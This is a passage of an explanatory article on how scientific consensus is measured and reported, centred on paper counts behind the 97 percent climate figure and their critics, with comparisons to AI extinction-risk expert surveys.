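# Measuring and communicating scientific consensus on climate change and on AI risk

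## What a scientific consensus is and why people measure it

Probably the best-known statistic about what scientists think is that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. A newer statistic is that the median artificial intelligence (AI) researcher puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 percent. Both are used to summarize what experts believe, but the first is the share of experts who agree with a claim, while the second is an estimate of how likely an event is.

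The climate figure is the share of scientists, or of their papers, that accept a given statement. It doesn't measure how sure each scientist is. The AI figure is the median of researchers' estimates of the probability of extinction, which was 5 percent. This doesn't mean that 5 percent of AI researchers expect extinction, or that they agree the chance is 5 percent. Half of them answered 5 percent or lower, half answered 5 percent or higher, and some gave much higher answers.

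Press coverage simplified both numbers. *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*, which John Cook and colleagues published in 2013, found that 97.1 percent of the research abstracts that took a position on human-caused global warming agreed that it was happening. According to Scientific American's *How to Determine the Scientific Consensus on Global Warming*, the popular media soon reduced this to 97 percent of scientists. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which covers more than extinction. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented the median answer as if it were the researchers' joint finding.

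### What the term covers

A scientific consensus is broad agreement among the relevant experts on a stated proposition. Almost every word of that leaves room for argument.

No rule sets how broad the agreement has to be. In *Open Questions in Scientific Consensus Messaging Research*, Landrum and Slater describe an experiment on genetically modified food in which people said what percentage of scientists would have to agree for there to be a consensus. Their answers averaged 62 percent but varied widely. Someone with that average threshold could take "consensus" to mean that more than a third of scientists disagree. Landrum and Slater also list several things the word can mean: a majority vote of an expert body, near-unanimity, the result a poll would give if anyone ran one, or a research literature that supports the proposition or takes it for granted.

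Measuring a consensus also requires deciding whose views are relevant. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes, in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, points out that most of the prominent doubters were not climate scientists. Her examples are Frederick Seitz, a retired solid-state physicist, and Michael Crichton, a novelist. Deciding who is a relevant expert is harder for AI. People who publish at machine-learning conferences know how the systems work but may have no particular skill at forecasting, as Grace and colleagues concede about their own respondents.

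A high percentage of agreement applies only to the proposition people agreed to, not to a stronger one. Oreskes tested the modest proposition that the global climate is changing and human activities are at least part of the reason. She writes that virtually all climate scientists accepted it while still arguing about how fast the change would come and what form it would take. She compares this with mid-century biology, where nobody in the field doubted evolution but there was plenty of dispute about its pace and manner.

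Scientists do not vote on contested questions, so there is no official tally. They learn what their colleagues think by reading papers, going to conferences and talking in hallways. Outsiders can do little of this, but they can read the statements of expert bodies. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has published several, and the US National Academy of Sciences endorsed its conclusion in 2001. Oreskes acknowledges that such statements could play down dissent among the members, and gives this as one reason to examine the papers themselves.

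### Agreement, truth and public knowledge

People often confuse three questions about scientific consensus: how many experts agree, whether their agreement is evidence that they are right, and whether the public knows about it. This is partly because sentences like "97 percent of scientists agree" make the questions easy to confuse.

Agreement among experts proves little by itself. Oreskes lists expert errors, including doctors prescribing arsenic for stomach complaints and geophysicists being confident that continents could not drift. Landrum and Slater write that, strictly speaking, we cannot assume a consensus gives a layperson reason to accept a claim. A consensus can be a useful guide because of how scientists reached it. If scientists in a field compete, are rewarded for finding mistakes, and review each other's work before publication, then a claim that nearly all of them still accept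 has survived a lot of hostile scrutiny. A layperson who relies on that consensus is using it in place of evidence that would take years to learn.

The consensus on human-caused warming rests on strong evidence. Thermometer records, tree rings, ice cores, boreholes and corals, all studied independently, show warming. Scientists also used the theory to make predictions that came true, some of them far from obvious. In 1980 the climatologist Suki Manabe predicted that warming would be strongest first in the polar regions, because melting ice exposes darker ground and water that absorb more sunlight. By 2004 an international assessment of the Arctic had concluded that this was happening. Some people who accept this evidence still dislike appeals to consensus. The economist Richard Tol, a persistent critic of Cook's study, told Scientific American that he would "rather convince people with arguments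 than with an appeal to authority or consensus".

AI researchers who estimate the probability of human extinction are predicting a future event, and they have no record of similar events to check their estimates against. Grace and colleagues warn against treating these predictions as a reliable guide to objective truth, but defend them as educated guesses from people who know the technology.

Public knowledge can lag far behind expert opinion. On climate, many people had heard of a dispute that specialists regarded as over. The AI case looks different because there was no agreed figure for the public to be wrong about. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), an online panic followed in September 2026 when millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers routinely debate and calculate the odds of human extinction, with estimates of 10 percent, 20 percent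 and sometimes far more.

### Why climate researchers began to count

Researchers began measuring the scientific consensus on climate change in response to a political claim that the science was uncertain. Common Dreams' *97% Global Warming Consensus Meets Resistance from Scientific Denialism* (2013) reports that in 1991 the Western Fuels Association, an American coal cooperative, launched a $510,000 campaign to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)". In 2003 Christine Whitman, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, said that consensus on the climate science had weakened during the review of a major agency report. The following year ExxonMobil ran advertisements that looked like newspaper columns on the opinion page of the *New York Times*. According to Oreskes, their message was that climate science was too uncertain to act on.

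The most quoted document from these years is a memo by Frank Luntz, a Republican pollster and language consultant, advising Republicans on how to talk to voters about the environment. Common Dreams (2012) dates its leak to 2003, though Luntz remembered it as 2002. Luntz argued that voters believed scientists had reached no consensus on global warming, and that their views would change if they came to believe the science was settled. Republicans should therefore "continue to make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue".

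In Frontline's 2006 interview *Frank Luntz*, the interviewer read this passage aloud and Luntz confirmed having written it. Luntz said that the memo dated mainly from 1997 and 1998, when the science was uncertain, and that the passage would not appear in anything written now. Later, the interviewer began to say "majority" and switched to "consensus". Luntz immediately said that consensus was the stronger word, because a majority could be 51 percent. In July 2019, in *Testimony of Dr. Frank I. Luntz*, Luntz (2019) told a committee of Senate Democrats that rising seas and fiercer storms were "happening". On the same day, Luntz posted a message about having changed opinion since "authoring a skeptical memo 18 years ago" (The Intercept, 2019).

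The tactics were based on the theory that what people think about scientists' agreement shapes what they think about the climate. Luntz's opponents came to hold the same theory. Cook argued that people will want to wait if they think scientists disagree and will want action if they think scientists agree. Other researchers later developed this idea into the gateway belief model. Luntz had worked from focus groups, so the memo is good evidence of what a skilled strategist expected to work, but much weaker evidence that it did work.

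Polls showed that many people underestimated how much scientists agreed. Cook calls this the consensus gap, the difference between how much experts agree and how much the public thinks they agree. In a poll reported by *Time* magazine in March 2006 and cited by Oreskes, 64 percent of Americans said that scientists disagreed about global warming.

Twenty years later, the gap remains. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), by climate communication researchers at Yale and George Mason universities, surveyed 1,068 American adults in April 2026. Of these, 54 percent said most scientists think global warming is happening, 25 percent said there is a lot of disagreement among scientists, and 19 percent didn't know enough to say. The difference between this 25 percent and the earlier poll's 64 percent can't be treated as progress, since nothing shows that the two polls used the same wording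 and choices. The 2026 question is also lenient, because it asks whether scientists think warming is happening, not whether they think humans cause it.

Researchers also measure the gap by asking people to estimate the share of experts who agree. This estimate is called perceived consensus. Scientific American describes an experiment in which 90 people in Perth, Australia, gave an average estimate of 70 percent.

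Oreskes attributes only part of this confusion to misleading campaigns. Journalists also gave a handful of dissenters far more attention than their numbers warranted. Scientists had little training in talking to the public, and some sneered at colleagues who tried. People could also easily mistake real disagreements about what governments should do, or how severe the effects would be, for disagreement about whether humans were warming the planet.

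Cook told Scientific American that "a part of what we were doing was closing that consensus gap." The 2013 study came out with press releases in four countries and a website that a public relations firm designed for free. This motive doesn't make the count wrong, but it does explain why arguments about the 97 percent figure have been as much about persuasion as about method.

### Kinds of study and the terms they share

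Researchers have gone about measuring expert opinion, and the effect of reporting it, in several ways:

- In a paper count, they observe what scientists wrote in published work, including how often they wrote nothing on the point.
- In a survey of scientists, they observe which answer people choose when someone puts the proposition to them directly.
- In a message experiment, they observe how members of the public answer after reading a statement about expert agreement, compared with people who read something else.
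- In a probability survey, they observe the number that each expert attaches to a possible event.
- In an expert panel, they observe the forecasts of a chosen group, whose members in some designs see each other's reasons and can revise.

The AI figure comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a probability survey. The research organisation AI Impacts ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*.

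An invented example can explain a few statistical terms that recur throughout this work. A town wants to know whether its old dam will fail in the next fifty years. It writes to 40 engineers, and 10 reply with these chances of failure, in percent: 1, 1, 3, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40, 70.

The median, the middle of the ordered list, is 5. The mean, which is the sum divided by ten, is 16. Without the two worried engineers who answered 40 and 70, the mean would drop to about 6 and the median would stay at 5. Both numbers are valid, because the median describes a typical engineer while the mean also reflects the few who are alarmed.

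The same answers can also produce different figures for agreement, depending on the proposition. All ten engineers think the dam could fail, nine think it will probably stand, and four put the risk at 10 percent or more. A journalist could truthfully report that 100, 90 or 40 percent of the engineers agree.

The response rate here is 25 percent, or 27.5 percent if the town counts an eleventh engineer who opened the form but gave up. A low rate doesn't distort the results if the engineers who didn't reply think much like those who did. But suppose the other 30 considered the dam safe and didn't bother to reply, and would all have answered 1 percent. The median for all 40 would then be 1 percent and the mean just under 5 percent. The difference between these figures and those from the replies is called non-response bias, and the town can't detect it from the replies alone.

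*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) shows how much survey results can depend on who answers. Before the event, the audience's mean answer to a version of the AI extinction question was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among the AI researchers in the 2023 survey. The audience had chosen to attend, which probably explains much of the gap, but the question's wording and answer format also differed, and AI had advanced for two more years.

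Suppose the town then asks half the engineers for the chance of failure within fifty years, and the other half how many years until the chance reaches 10 percent. If the two sets of answers are inconsistent, the town has found a framing effect, a change in answers caused by the wording or format of what should be the same question. Grace and colleagues found a large one when they asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 50 percent point was 17 years away when researchers had to name a year for a given probability, but 34 years away when they had to give a probability for a given year.

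Finally, the town sends half its residents a leaflet with the engineers' views and then asks everyone to rate their worry from 0 to 100. Leaflet readers average 54 and the rest average 50. A four-point difference is a larger effect when residents' answers vary less, so researchers divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of that variation. If the standard deviation is 20, the effect size is 4/20, or 0.2. Researchers write it as *d*, or as *g* when they correct for small samples, and usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. If answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.2 means that about 58 percent of leaflet readers are more worried than the average resident who got no leaflet, compared with 50 percent if the leaflet had no effect. Grace and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they added one more example to their definition of AI safety research, which shifted answers about how much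 priority it deserves by a *d* of 0.03.

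## Counting papers: how the 97 percent figure was made

In December 2004 *Science* published a one-page essay by Oreskes that became the starting point for later paper counts. Oreskes searched scientific journals for any dissent that expert bodies might have played down in their statements.

Oreskes searched the ISI database, an index of academic journals, for papers from 1993 to 2003 with the keywords "global climate change". Some of the results had nothing to do with climate change despite their keywords. Without them, 928 papers remained. Oreskes and two research assistants read the abstracts, the short summaries printed at the head of each paper, and sorted them into six categories:

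- explicit endorsement of the consensus position
- evaluation of the impacts of climate change
- proposals for limiting it (mitigation)
- methods
- the climate of the distant past (paleoclimate)
- rejection of the consensus position

The first three categories held 75 percent of the papers, and Oreskes counted all of these as accepting the consensus, explicitly or by implication. The inference is fairly safe for papers on mitigation, since someone who proposes cutting emissions to slow warming presumably thinks that emissions cause it. It is less safe for papers on impacts, because a biologist can study how warmer water affects fish without having a view on why the water warmed. Oreskes admitted that some of these researchers might believe the change was natural. The other 25 percent of papers dealt with methods or paleoclimate and took no position, and no paper rejected the consensus.

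The essay first gave the keywords as "climate change". Science's *Corrections and Clarifications* (2005) corrected them to "global climate change" the following month. The correction matters for repeating the search because the shorter phrase returns many more papers.

Oreskes found that none of the 928 papers disagreed. Two weeks after the essay, *Statistical analysis of consensus* (2004), published on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, described the result as 100 percent of the roughly 75 percent of papers that dealt with the question. Both methods give 100 percent when no paper disagrees, but a single disagreeing paper would make their results differ, because the first method includes all the papers and the second only those that dealt with the question.

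### Rating 11,944 abstracts

The 97 percent figure comes from *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*. The paper began as a volunteer project at Skeptical Science, a website that Cook runs to rebut arguments against mainstream climate science. In March 2012 the team searched the Web of Science, an index of journals, for articles from 1991 to 2011 on the topics "global warming" or "global climate change". After an update in May they had 12,465 papers. They removed 186 that were not peer-reviewed, 288 that were not about climate and 47 that had no abstract, which left 11,944. This was far more than Oreskes had read but still a fraction of the field, since a search for "climate change" over the same years produced 43,548 papers.

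Twenty-four volunteers rated the abstracts, and twelve of them made 97.4 percent of the ratings. A web system assigned abstracts at random and showed only the title and text, hiding the authors, journal and date so that a famous name couldn't sway the rater. For each abstract, the rater chose a type of research, much as Oreskes had, and then an endorsement level from 1 to 7. The examples below paraphrase real abstracts.

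| Level | What the abstract does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Explicit endorsement, with quantification | States that humans are the main cause of recent warming | Rising greenhouse gas concentrations caused most of the warming of the 20th century |
| 2. Explicit endorsement, without quantification | States that humans are causing warming, or treats this as a known fact | Emissions of many greenhouse gases contribute to climate change |
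| 3. Implicit endorsement | Assumes that humans are causing warming | Storing carbon in soil is important for limiting climate change |
| 4. No position | Does not mention the cause | Surface air temperature has risen about 0.5 °C since the middle of 1992 |
| 5. Implicit rejection | Implies that humans have had little effect | Natural causes could plausibly account for most or all of the century's warming |
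| 6. Explicit rejection, without quantification | Denies or plays down human-caused warming | The temperature record gives little support to a catastrophic view of the greenhouse effect |
| 7. Explicit rejection, with quantification | States that humans have caused less than half of the warming | The human contribution to carbon dioxide and to warming is negligible |

Two people rated each abstract independently. At first they chose different endorsement levels for 33 percent of the abstracts, which is a lot for a scale with written definitions. They could then compare ratings, while remaining anonymous, and explain or change them. This cut the disagreements to 16 percent, or about 1,900 abstracts, and a third person settled those. Many of the disputes could not have affected the final percentage much. For instance, if one rater chose level 2 and the other level 3, the abstract counted as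 an endorsement either way.

Level 4 mixed abstracts that didn't mention the cause of warming with abstracts that called the cause unsettled, which is itself a position. The team therefore reread a random 1,000 of the level 4 abstracts to look for expressions of uncertainty. The paper reports 40 uncertain abstracts in the full set. That total appears to be scaled up from the sample, since five in 1,000 would imply 40 among the 7,970 at level 4.

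### The arithmetic

The final ratings came out as follows.

| Position on human-caused warming | Abstracts | Share of all abstracts | Share of abstracts with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses (levels 1 to 3) | 3,896 | 32.6% | 97.1% |
| No position | 7,930 | 66.4% | not counted |
| Rejects (levels 5 to 7) | 78 | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Uncertain | 40 | 0.3% | 1.0% |

To get the headline figure, the team set aside the 7,930 abstracts with no position. That left 3,896 + 78 + 40 = 4,014 abstracts, and 3,896 divided by 4,014 is 97.1 percent. The figure therefore describes about a third of the abstracts that the volunteers read. The main dispute about the study is whether it was right to set the others aside.

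The uncertain abstracts have a disproportionate effect on the result. Without them, the figure would be 3,896 out of 3,974, or 98.0 percent. If the estimate of 40 does rest on five abstracts in a sample of 1,000, the true number could easily be anywhere from about 13 to 93, which would put the headline figure between 95.8 and 97.7 percent. The method therefore can't support the decimal in "97.1". A conference poster by Green, Richardson and colleagues, from the same team, gives 98.2 percent for the abstracts, which the published tallies don't reproduce.

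The figure is much less sensitive to mistakes about which abstracts took a position. If the raters wrongly saw an implicit endorsement in 500 abstracts that had no position, moving all 500 to level 4 would lower the figure only to 96.6 percent. Missed rejections would lower it more, because the raters found so few rejections. If they had overlooked as many as they found, the figure would be 95.2 percent.

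The total of 3,896 endorsements also combines claims of different strength. Only 64 abstracts stated that humans are the main cause of recent warming (level 1). Another 922 stated or took as fact that humans are causing warming but didn't say how much, and 2,910, three-quarters of the total, only implied that humans are causing it. The 97.1 percent is good evidence that papers which touch on the cause accept a human role. It is much weaker evidence of how many attribute most of the warming to humans, since few abstracts addressed that.

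The team also counted scientists. Of those whose abstracts took a position, 98.4 percent endorsed human-caused warming. This is higher than the figure for papers partly because endorsing abstracts averaged 3.4 authors, while rejecting ones averaged 2.0.

### Asking the authors

The volunteers who read the abstracts all accepted human-caused warming themselves, so they might have read agreement into neutral text. Because an abstract is a few sentences long, they could also have missed positions that appeared only in the body of a paper. A second round of rating by the same volunteers would not have exposed either problem, so the team consulted the people who had written the papers.

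The team emailed 8,547 authors and asked them to rate their own papers on the same scale, based on the full text. Of these, 1,200 (14 percent) replied. After the same exclusions, the team had self-ratings for 2,142 papers, which it could compare with its own ratings of the abstracts.

| Position | Volunteers, from the abstract | Authors, from the whole paper |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses | 791 (36.9%) | 1,342 (62.7%) |
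| No position or uncertain | 1,339 (62.5%) | 761 (35.5%) |
| Rejects | 12 (0.6%) | 39 (1.8%) |

When authors rated their own papers, the share with no position fell from the volunteers' 62.5 percent to 35.5 percent. Authors rated 53.8 percent of the papers whose abstracts took no position as endorsing human-caused warming. This is strong evidence that the volunteers did not exaggerate the number of endorsements. On average, authors placed their papers 0.6 of a level closer to full endorsement than the volunteers did.

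Among the self-rated papers that took a position, 1,342 out of 1,381 endorsed human-caused warming, which is 97.2 percent. The close match with 97.1 percent is partly luck, because the two figures come from different sets of papers and treat uncertain ones differently. For the 2,142 papers that both groups rated, the abstracts give 791 endorsements to 12 rejections, or 98.5 percent agreement. A paper's position was often missing from its abstract, especially if it was a rejection. Rating whole papers more than tripled the number of rejections and raised endorsements by 70 percent, which lowered agreement by a little over a point.

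The survey asked authors what each paper said and told them it was not asking for their personal opinion, so it can't show what they believed. Also, 86 percent of the authors didn't reply. If authors with dissenting papers were more or less likely to reply than others, the 97.2 percent figure is off by an unknown amount.

Cook and colleagues could compare their ratings with earlier counts because the samples overlapped. Repeating Oreskes's search gave them 894 usable papers, and they too found no rejections. But they judged that only 28 percent of the abstracts endorsed human-caused warming, against Oreskes's 75 percent. The difference comes from the papers on impacts and mitigation, which Oreskes had counted as implicit acceptance regardless of their wording. Authors had rated 71 of the 894 papers themselves and judged that 69 percent of those endorsed human-caused warming, so Oreskes's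 assumption came closer to the authors' own view than the stricter reading did.

The results from Cook's team agreed less well with a 2008 count by Schulte. Schulte had read 539 abstracts from 2004 to early 2007 and found that 45 percent endorsed the consensus and 6 percent rejected it, so about 88 percent of those with a position endorsed it. Cook's team got 97 percent for nearly the same set of papers and counted no explicit rejections, while Schulte counted six. The team suggested that its stricter criteria had put more abstracts in the "no position" group, but Schulte had not published enough detail for the team to explain the gap.

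### Counting only the rejections

The geochemist James Lawrence Powell thought that looking for endorsements was a mistake, because scientists seldom bother to endorse the ruling theory of their field. In *Consensus Methodology*, he describes going through hundreds of papers on plate tectonics, evolution and meteorite craters without finding one endorsement. But a scientist with solid evidence against a ruling theory has a strong incentive to publish it. Powell therefore searched for rejections and counted every other paper as part of the consensus.

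For 2013 and 2014, Powell searched the Web of Science for "climate change" and the two phrases Cook's team had used, and found 24,210 articles. Five of them rejected human-caused warming. *Climate Scientists Virtually Unanimous* (2015) reports that 4 of the 69,406 authors, or one in 17,352, rejected it, which puts the consensus above 99.99 percent. Similar searches found one rejection among 3,517 articles for 2012 and one among 14,524 for 2015.

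Powell then did the same for 2019. A first count covered 11,602 articles published between January and August and found no rejections. *No room for denialists* (Koop, 2019) reported this as a 100 percent consensus. The count for the full year covered 21,813 articles and also found no rejections.

Powell had too many articles to read in full, so he read the titles of all 21,813. Where a title suggested that the paper might question human-caused warming, he read the abstract and sometimes the article. To count as a rejection, a paper had to state clearly that the theory was false or that something else explained the rise in temperature better. This made it much harder for a paper to count as a rejection than in Cook's study. The method would miss a sceptical paper with a bland title, and the author survey had already shown that a paper can reject the theory without this being clear from its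 abstract.

One borderline case shows how strict Powell's definition of rejection was. Varotsos and Efstathiou found a mismatch between satellite measurements of the lower atmosphere and the theory's predictions, and concluded that the data could not reliably support the existence of human-caused greenhouse warming. Powell classed this as a discrepancy of the kind every theory has, not as a rejection. Another reader might well have put the paper at Cook's "uncertain" level or among the rejections. Counting it as a rejection would change 100 percent to 99.995 percent, which makes no practical difference but would mean the literature was not unanimous.

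### A later sample under both rules

Cook's team and Powell had applied different rules to different papers, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap between 97 and 99.99 percent comes from the rules. Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, applied both rules to one sample. They searched the Web of Science for "climate change", "global climate change" and "global warming" and found 88,125 English-language articles added between 2012 and November 2020. They rated the abstracts of 3,000 randomly chosen papers on Cook's seven levels, with authors, journals and dates hidden.

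They excluded 282 of the 3,000 papers, mostly from social science and education, as not climate-related. Among the remaining 2,718 they found 845 endorsements, 1,869 abstracts with no position and 4 rejections. If everything except a rejection counts as agreement, the consensus is 2,714 out of 2,718, or 99.85 percent. If only abstracts with a position count, it is 845 out of 849, or 99.53 percent.

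The same arithmetic works on the 2013 ratings, so the two samples can stand side by side.

| Rule | Cook and colleagues, 1991–2011 | Lynas and colleagues, 2012–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsements as a share of all abstracts | 32.6% | 31.1% |
| Endorsements as a share of abstracts with a position | 97.1% | 99.5% |
| Abstracts that do not reject, as a share of all abstracts | 99.3% | 99.9% |

Applying Powell's rule to the 2013 data therefore gives more than 99 percent with the same ratings. The 78 rejections make up 1.9 percent of 4,014 abstracts but only 0.7 percent of 11,944. Counting only the 24 abstracts that explicitly rejected human-caused warming as rejections would raise the figure to 99.8 percent.

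The rule explains only part of the difference, since the later sample still comes out more than two points higher under Cook's own rule. About one point of this is due to the uncertain abstracts, which Cook's team counted against the consensus and which were absent from the later random sample. The rest reflects a fall in rejections, from about 1 abstract in 150 to 1 in 680. The later estimate is rough because it rests on only four rejections, but the later paper's 95 percent confidence interval under Cook's rule runs from 98.80 to 99.87 percent, wholly above 97.1. Most likely, papers disputing human-caused warming became rarer. A difference in rating could also have contributed, because Lynas rated all the abstracts alone and did not survey their authors.

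Lynas and colleagues also searched deliberately for dissent. They wrote software that compared the sceptical papers in Cook's set with the others and picked out the 150 words that best predicted scepticism. They deleted words that seemed to be there by chance, such as "walk", and kept ones like "cosmic" and "rays". They then scored all 88,125 papers and read the 1,000 with the highest scores. They found 28 sceptical papers, 12 of them among the top 50. These papers often argued that cosmic rays, the Sun or natural fluctuations were driving the climate.

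One of the 28 was already in the random sample, so the total came to 31 known sceptical papers. That caps the consensus at about 99.97 percent, since the search can't have caught every sceptical paper. It probably missed most of them, because four rejections in a random 3,000 would imply about 118 in the full set, though the true number could be anywhere from about 30 to 300. Software that learns from old sceptical papers will be good at finding new ones that use the same vocabulary but poor at finding new arguments.

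A search for the two phrases that Cook's team used would also have missed most of the sceptical papers that Lynas and colleagues found, because those papers contained "climate change" without "global" in front. Cook's team may therefore have missed some rejections from earlier years, and many more papers that didn't reject anything.

### Counting with language models

People read slowly, so both later counts took shortcuts, using titles or a sample. Large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, could rate every abstract. Researchers have begun to try this in fields where the answer is less settled than for climate. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) had models score papers' claims about high-temperature superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance at temperatures unusually high for this effect. Physicists still dispute how these materials work,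 and the researchers chose the subject because it was hard.

The overall distribution of opinion scores stayed stable when the researchers reworded the instructions or switched to another model. This doesn't show that the models scored each paper the same way every time, or that the scores were right, since different models can share the same mistakes. Checking the scores would require something like Cook's author survey. The study also found that agreement differed between families of materials and changed over time, so a single percentage for the whole field would have been misleading. *Quantifying Scientific Consensus in Biomedical Hypotheses via LLM-Assisted Literature Screening* describes a similar effort in medicine, where results conflict and depend heavily on context, and identifies this complexity as a main reason why models hallucinate (produce false statements that sound plausible).

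A fast model would remove the need to sample climate papers and make it practical to read whole articles, where more of the rejections are. Someone would still have to choose the classification rule and tell the model, for example, whether a study of fish in warming water counts as agreement or as no position.

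## Objections to the paper counts and the replies

Critics of the paper counts have mostly targeted Cook's 2013 study, which produced the figure people quote. Some accept its conclusion. Tol (2014), in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature*, wrote that the literature "overwhelmingly supports the hypothesis that climate change is caused by humans", but argued that Cook's team had not demonstrated this.

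### Abstracts that take no position

Two thirds of the abstracts that Cook's team rated took no position on the cause of global warming. Endorsements make up 32.6 percent of all the abstracts and 97.1 percent of those that took a position. A critic can fairly ask why a study of agreement should exclude most of the abstracts it rated.

*Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* gives much the same answer as Powell: scientists write about open questions, not about what everyone in their field accepts. The usual comparison is with plate tectonics, which would show close to zero support if support were counted as a share of all papers.

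The comparison shows that nearly all scientists can agree on a claim even when only a small share of papers endorse it. It doesn't justify counting silence as agreement, because that assumes the matter is settled, which is what the study set out to measure. An author may also say nothing about the cause of warming because it has no bearing on the paper, or because the author has doubts but leaves them out of the abstract.

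Dentelski, Damari and colleagues (2023) made this objection in *Ninety-Nine Percent?* to the later count by Lynas and colleagues, which reached 99.85 percent by treating every abstract that took no position as agreement. Treating those abstracts as disagreement would give 32 percent, so Dentelski and colleagues argued that the data only place the consensus between 32 and 99.8 percent, though they conceded that neither extreme is realistic. Their 32 percent is slightly too high because they divided 892 endorsements by 2,718 climate papers, and 47 of those endorsements came from papers that Lynas and colleagues had excluded as not about climate. The correct share is 845 out of 2,718, or 31.1 percent.

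Dentelski and colleagues also tested whether a paper can reject the mainstream view without its abstract showing it. They drew 50 papers at random from lists on two sceptical websites, read them in full to confirm that they rejected the mainstream view, and had two people rate the abstracts on the seven-level scale. When the two ratings were averaged, 54 percent of the abstracts came out at level 4 or lower, so Lynas's headline rule would have counted them as agreeing. Using the higher rating for each paper gave 50 percent, and the lower gave 88 percent. They call this the "mellow abstract bias" and suggest that authors tone down their abstracts to avoid putting off reviewers.

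The test measures the share of sceptical papers whose abstracts don't reveal their position. The consensus figure depends on how many of the abstracts that state no position belong to sceptical papers, and that share can be much smaller. Lynas found four rejections among 2,718 abstracts. If reading abstracts misses 54 percent of sceptical papers, the true number is about 9. If it misses 88 percent, the number is about 33, and the share of papers that don't reject human-caused warming falls from 99.85 to 98.8 percent.

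Lynas and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. But Cook's author survey had already addressed the same question more fully, because authors could report both endorsements and rejections that their abstracts left out. Authors found endorsements in about 720 of the 1,339 papers whose abstracts took no position. They rated only 39 papers in the whole survey as rejecting the consensus. At least 11 of those had abstracts that the volunteers had read as endorsements, going by the 1.4 percent rate in Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2014), *Reply to ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature’*. That leaves at most 28 rejections among the papers whose abstracts took no position, or about one for every 25 endorsements.

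Cook and colleagues extended the authors' ratings to the full set and estimated that 7,603 of the 11,944 papers take a position somewhere in their text and that 96.7 percent of these endorse human-caused warming. By that estimate, about 62 percent of all the papers endorse it, nearly double the share of abstracts that do. Only 14 percent of authors replied, so the size of the error is unknown, but the estimate is still much better evidence about papers whose abstracts state no position than an assumption in either direction. The “97 percent of climate papers say humans are causing warming” claim is false, because many papers don't mention the cause. That omission gives little reason to think that agreement among the scientists who wrote those papers is far below 97 percent.

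### What the papers agreed to

Legates, Soon and colleagues (2015) made a more radical recalculation in *Climate Consensus and ‘Misinformation’* and got a consensus of 0.3 percent. They defined the consensus as the claim that humans caused most of the warming since 1950, which only the 64 abstracts at level 1 stated. According to Tol, they judged that the volunteers had rated 23 of those 64 wrongly, which leaves 41 of the 11,944 abstracts.

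In their self-published rebuttal, *24 Critical Errors in Tol (2014)*, Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2014) called this an "impossible expectation" because it demands a precise figure for the human share from papers on other subjects. They also objected that Legates and colleagues had compared the 41 abstracts with the whole set, including abstracts that took no position, and had never calculated the level of agreement under their own definition.

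In the published ratings, the strict counterpart of level 1 is level 7, which contains the 9 abstracts stating that humans caused less than half of the warming. The method that gives 0.3 percent for the consensus gives 0.08 percent for the opposite view. Of the 73 abstracts that put the human share above or below half, 64 (87.7 percent) put it above. Using Legates's count of 41 instead of 64 lowers the share to 82 percent.

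| Abstracts counted as agreeing | Abstracts they are compared with | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, less the 23 that Legates disputed | All | 41 / 11,944 | 0.3% |
| Level 1 | All | 64 / 11,944 | 0.5% |
| Levels 1 to 3 | All | 3,896 / 11,944 | 32.6% |
| Level 1 | Levels 1 and 7 | 64 / 73 | 87.7% |
| Levels 1 to 3 | Levels 1 to 3 and 5 to 7, plus uncertain | 3,896 / 4,014 | 97.1% |
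| Levels 1 and 2 | Levels 1, 2, 6 and 7 | 986 / 1,010 | 97.6% |
| Levels 1 to 3 | Levels 1 to 3 and 5 to 7 | 3,896 / 3,974 | 98.0% |
| All except levels 5 to 7 | All | 11,866 / 11,944 | 99.3% |

The very low results come from dividing a narrow group of endorsements by the total number of abstracts in the set. Applying the same strict standard to endorsements and rejections leaves 64 endorsements out of 73 abstracts, or 87.7 percent. That is still high, but it is noticeably lower than 97 percent and rests on few abstracts. If the 73 are treated as a random sample, the result is compatible with a true share of about 78 to 93 percent. In Lynas's sample of 3,000, the same standard left 19 endorsements and 1 rejection.

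Authors' ratings of their own papers are better evidence on the strict claim, because a whole paper has more room than an abstract to say how much of the warming is due to humans. Cook and colleagues report that 96 to 98 percent of the self-rated papers agreed under each of three definitions, the strictest being that humans are the primary cause of warming since 1951.

Legates and colleagues did have a point about the wording, because Cook's team defined the consensus inconsistently. The introduction to the 2013 paper defines it as the view that human activity is very likely causing *most* of the current warming, but the abstract drops "most". The 2014 reply restores it, describing levels 1 to 3 as endorsements of the view that most recent warming is man-made, although an abstract could be rated level 2 or 3 without any statement about the human share. Dentelski and colleagues make the same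 complaint about Lynas's study, pointing out that a paper can accept that humans contributed to warming while denying that they caused most of it.

Sympathetic readers also misstated the claim. Conway (2013) wrote in *Global warming consensus*, a post on NASA's climate website, that 32.6 percent of the abstracts "explicitly endorsed" human-caused warming, but three quarters of those endorsements were implicit.

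The count therefore supports the claim that about 97 percent of the papers whose abstracts take a position on whether humans are causing global warming accept that they are. This claim is stronger than saying that humans have had some trivial effect, because abstracts that played down the human role counted as rejections. It is weaker than saying that humans caused most of the warming, a question on which only 73 abstracts give an explicit opinion.

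### Mistakes by the raters

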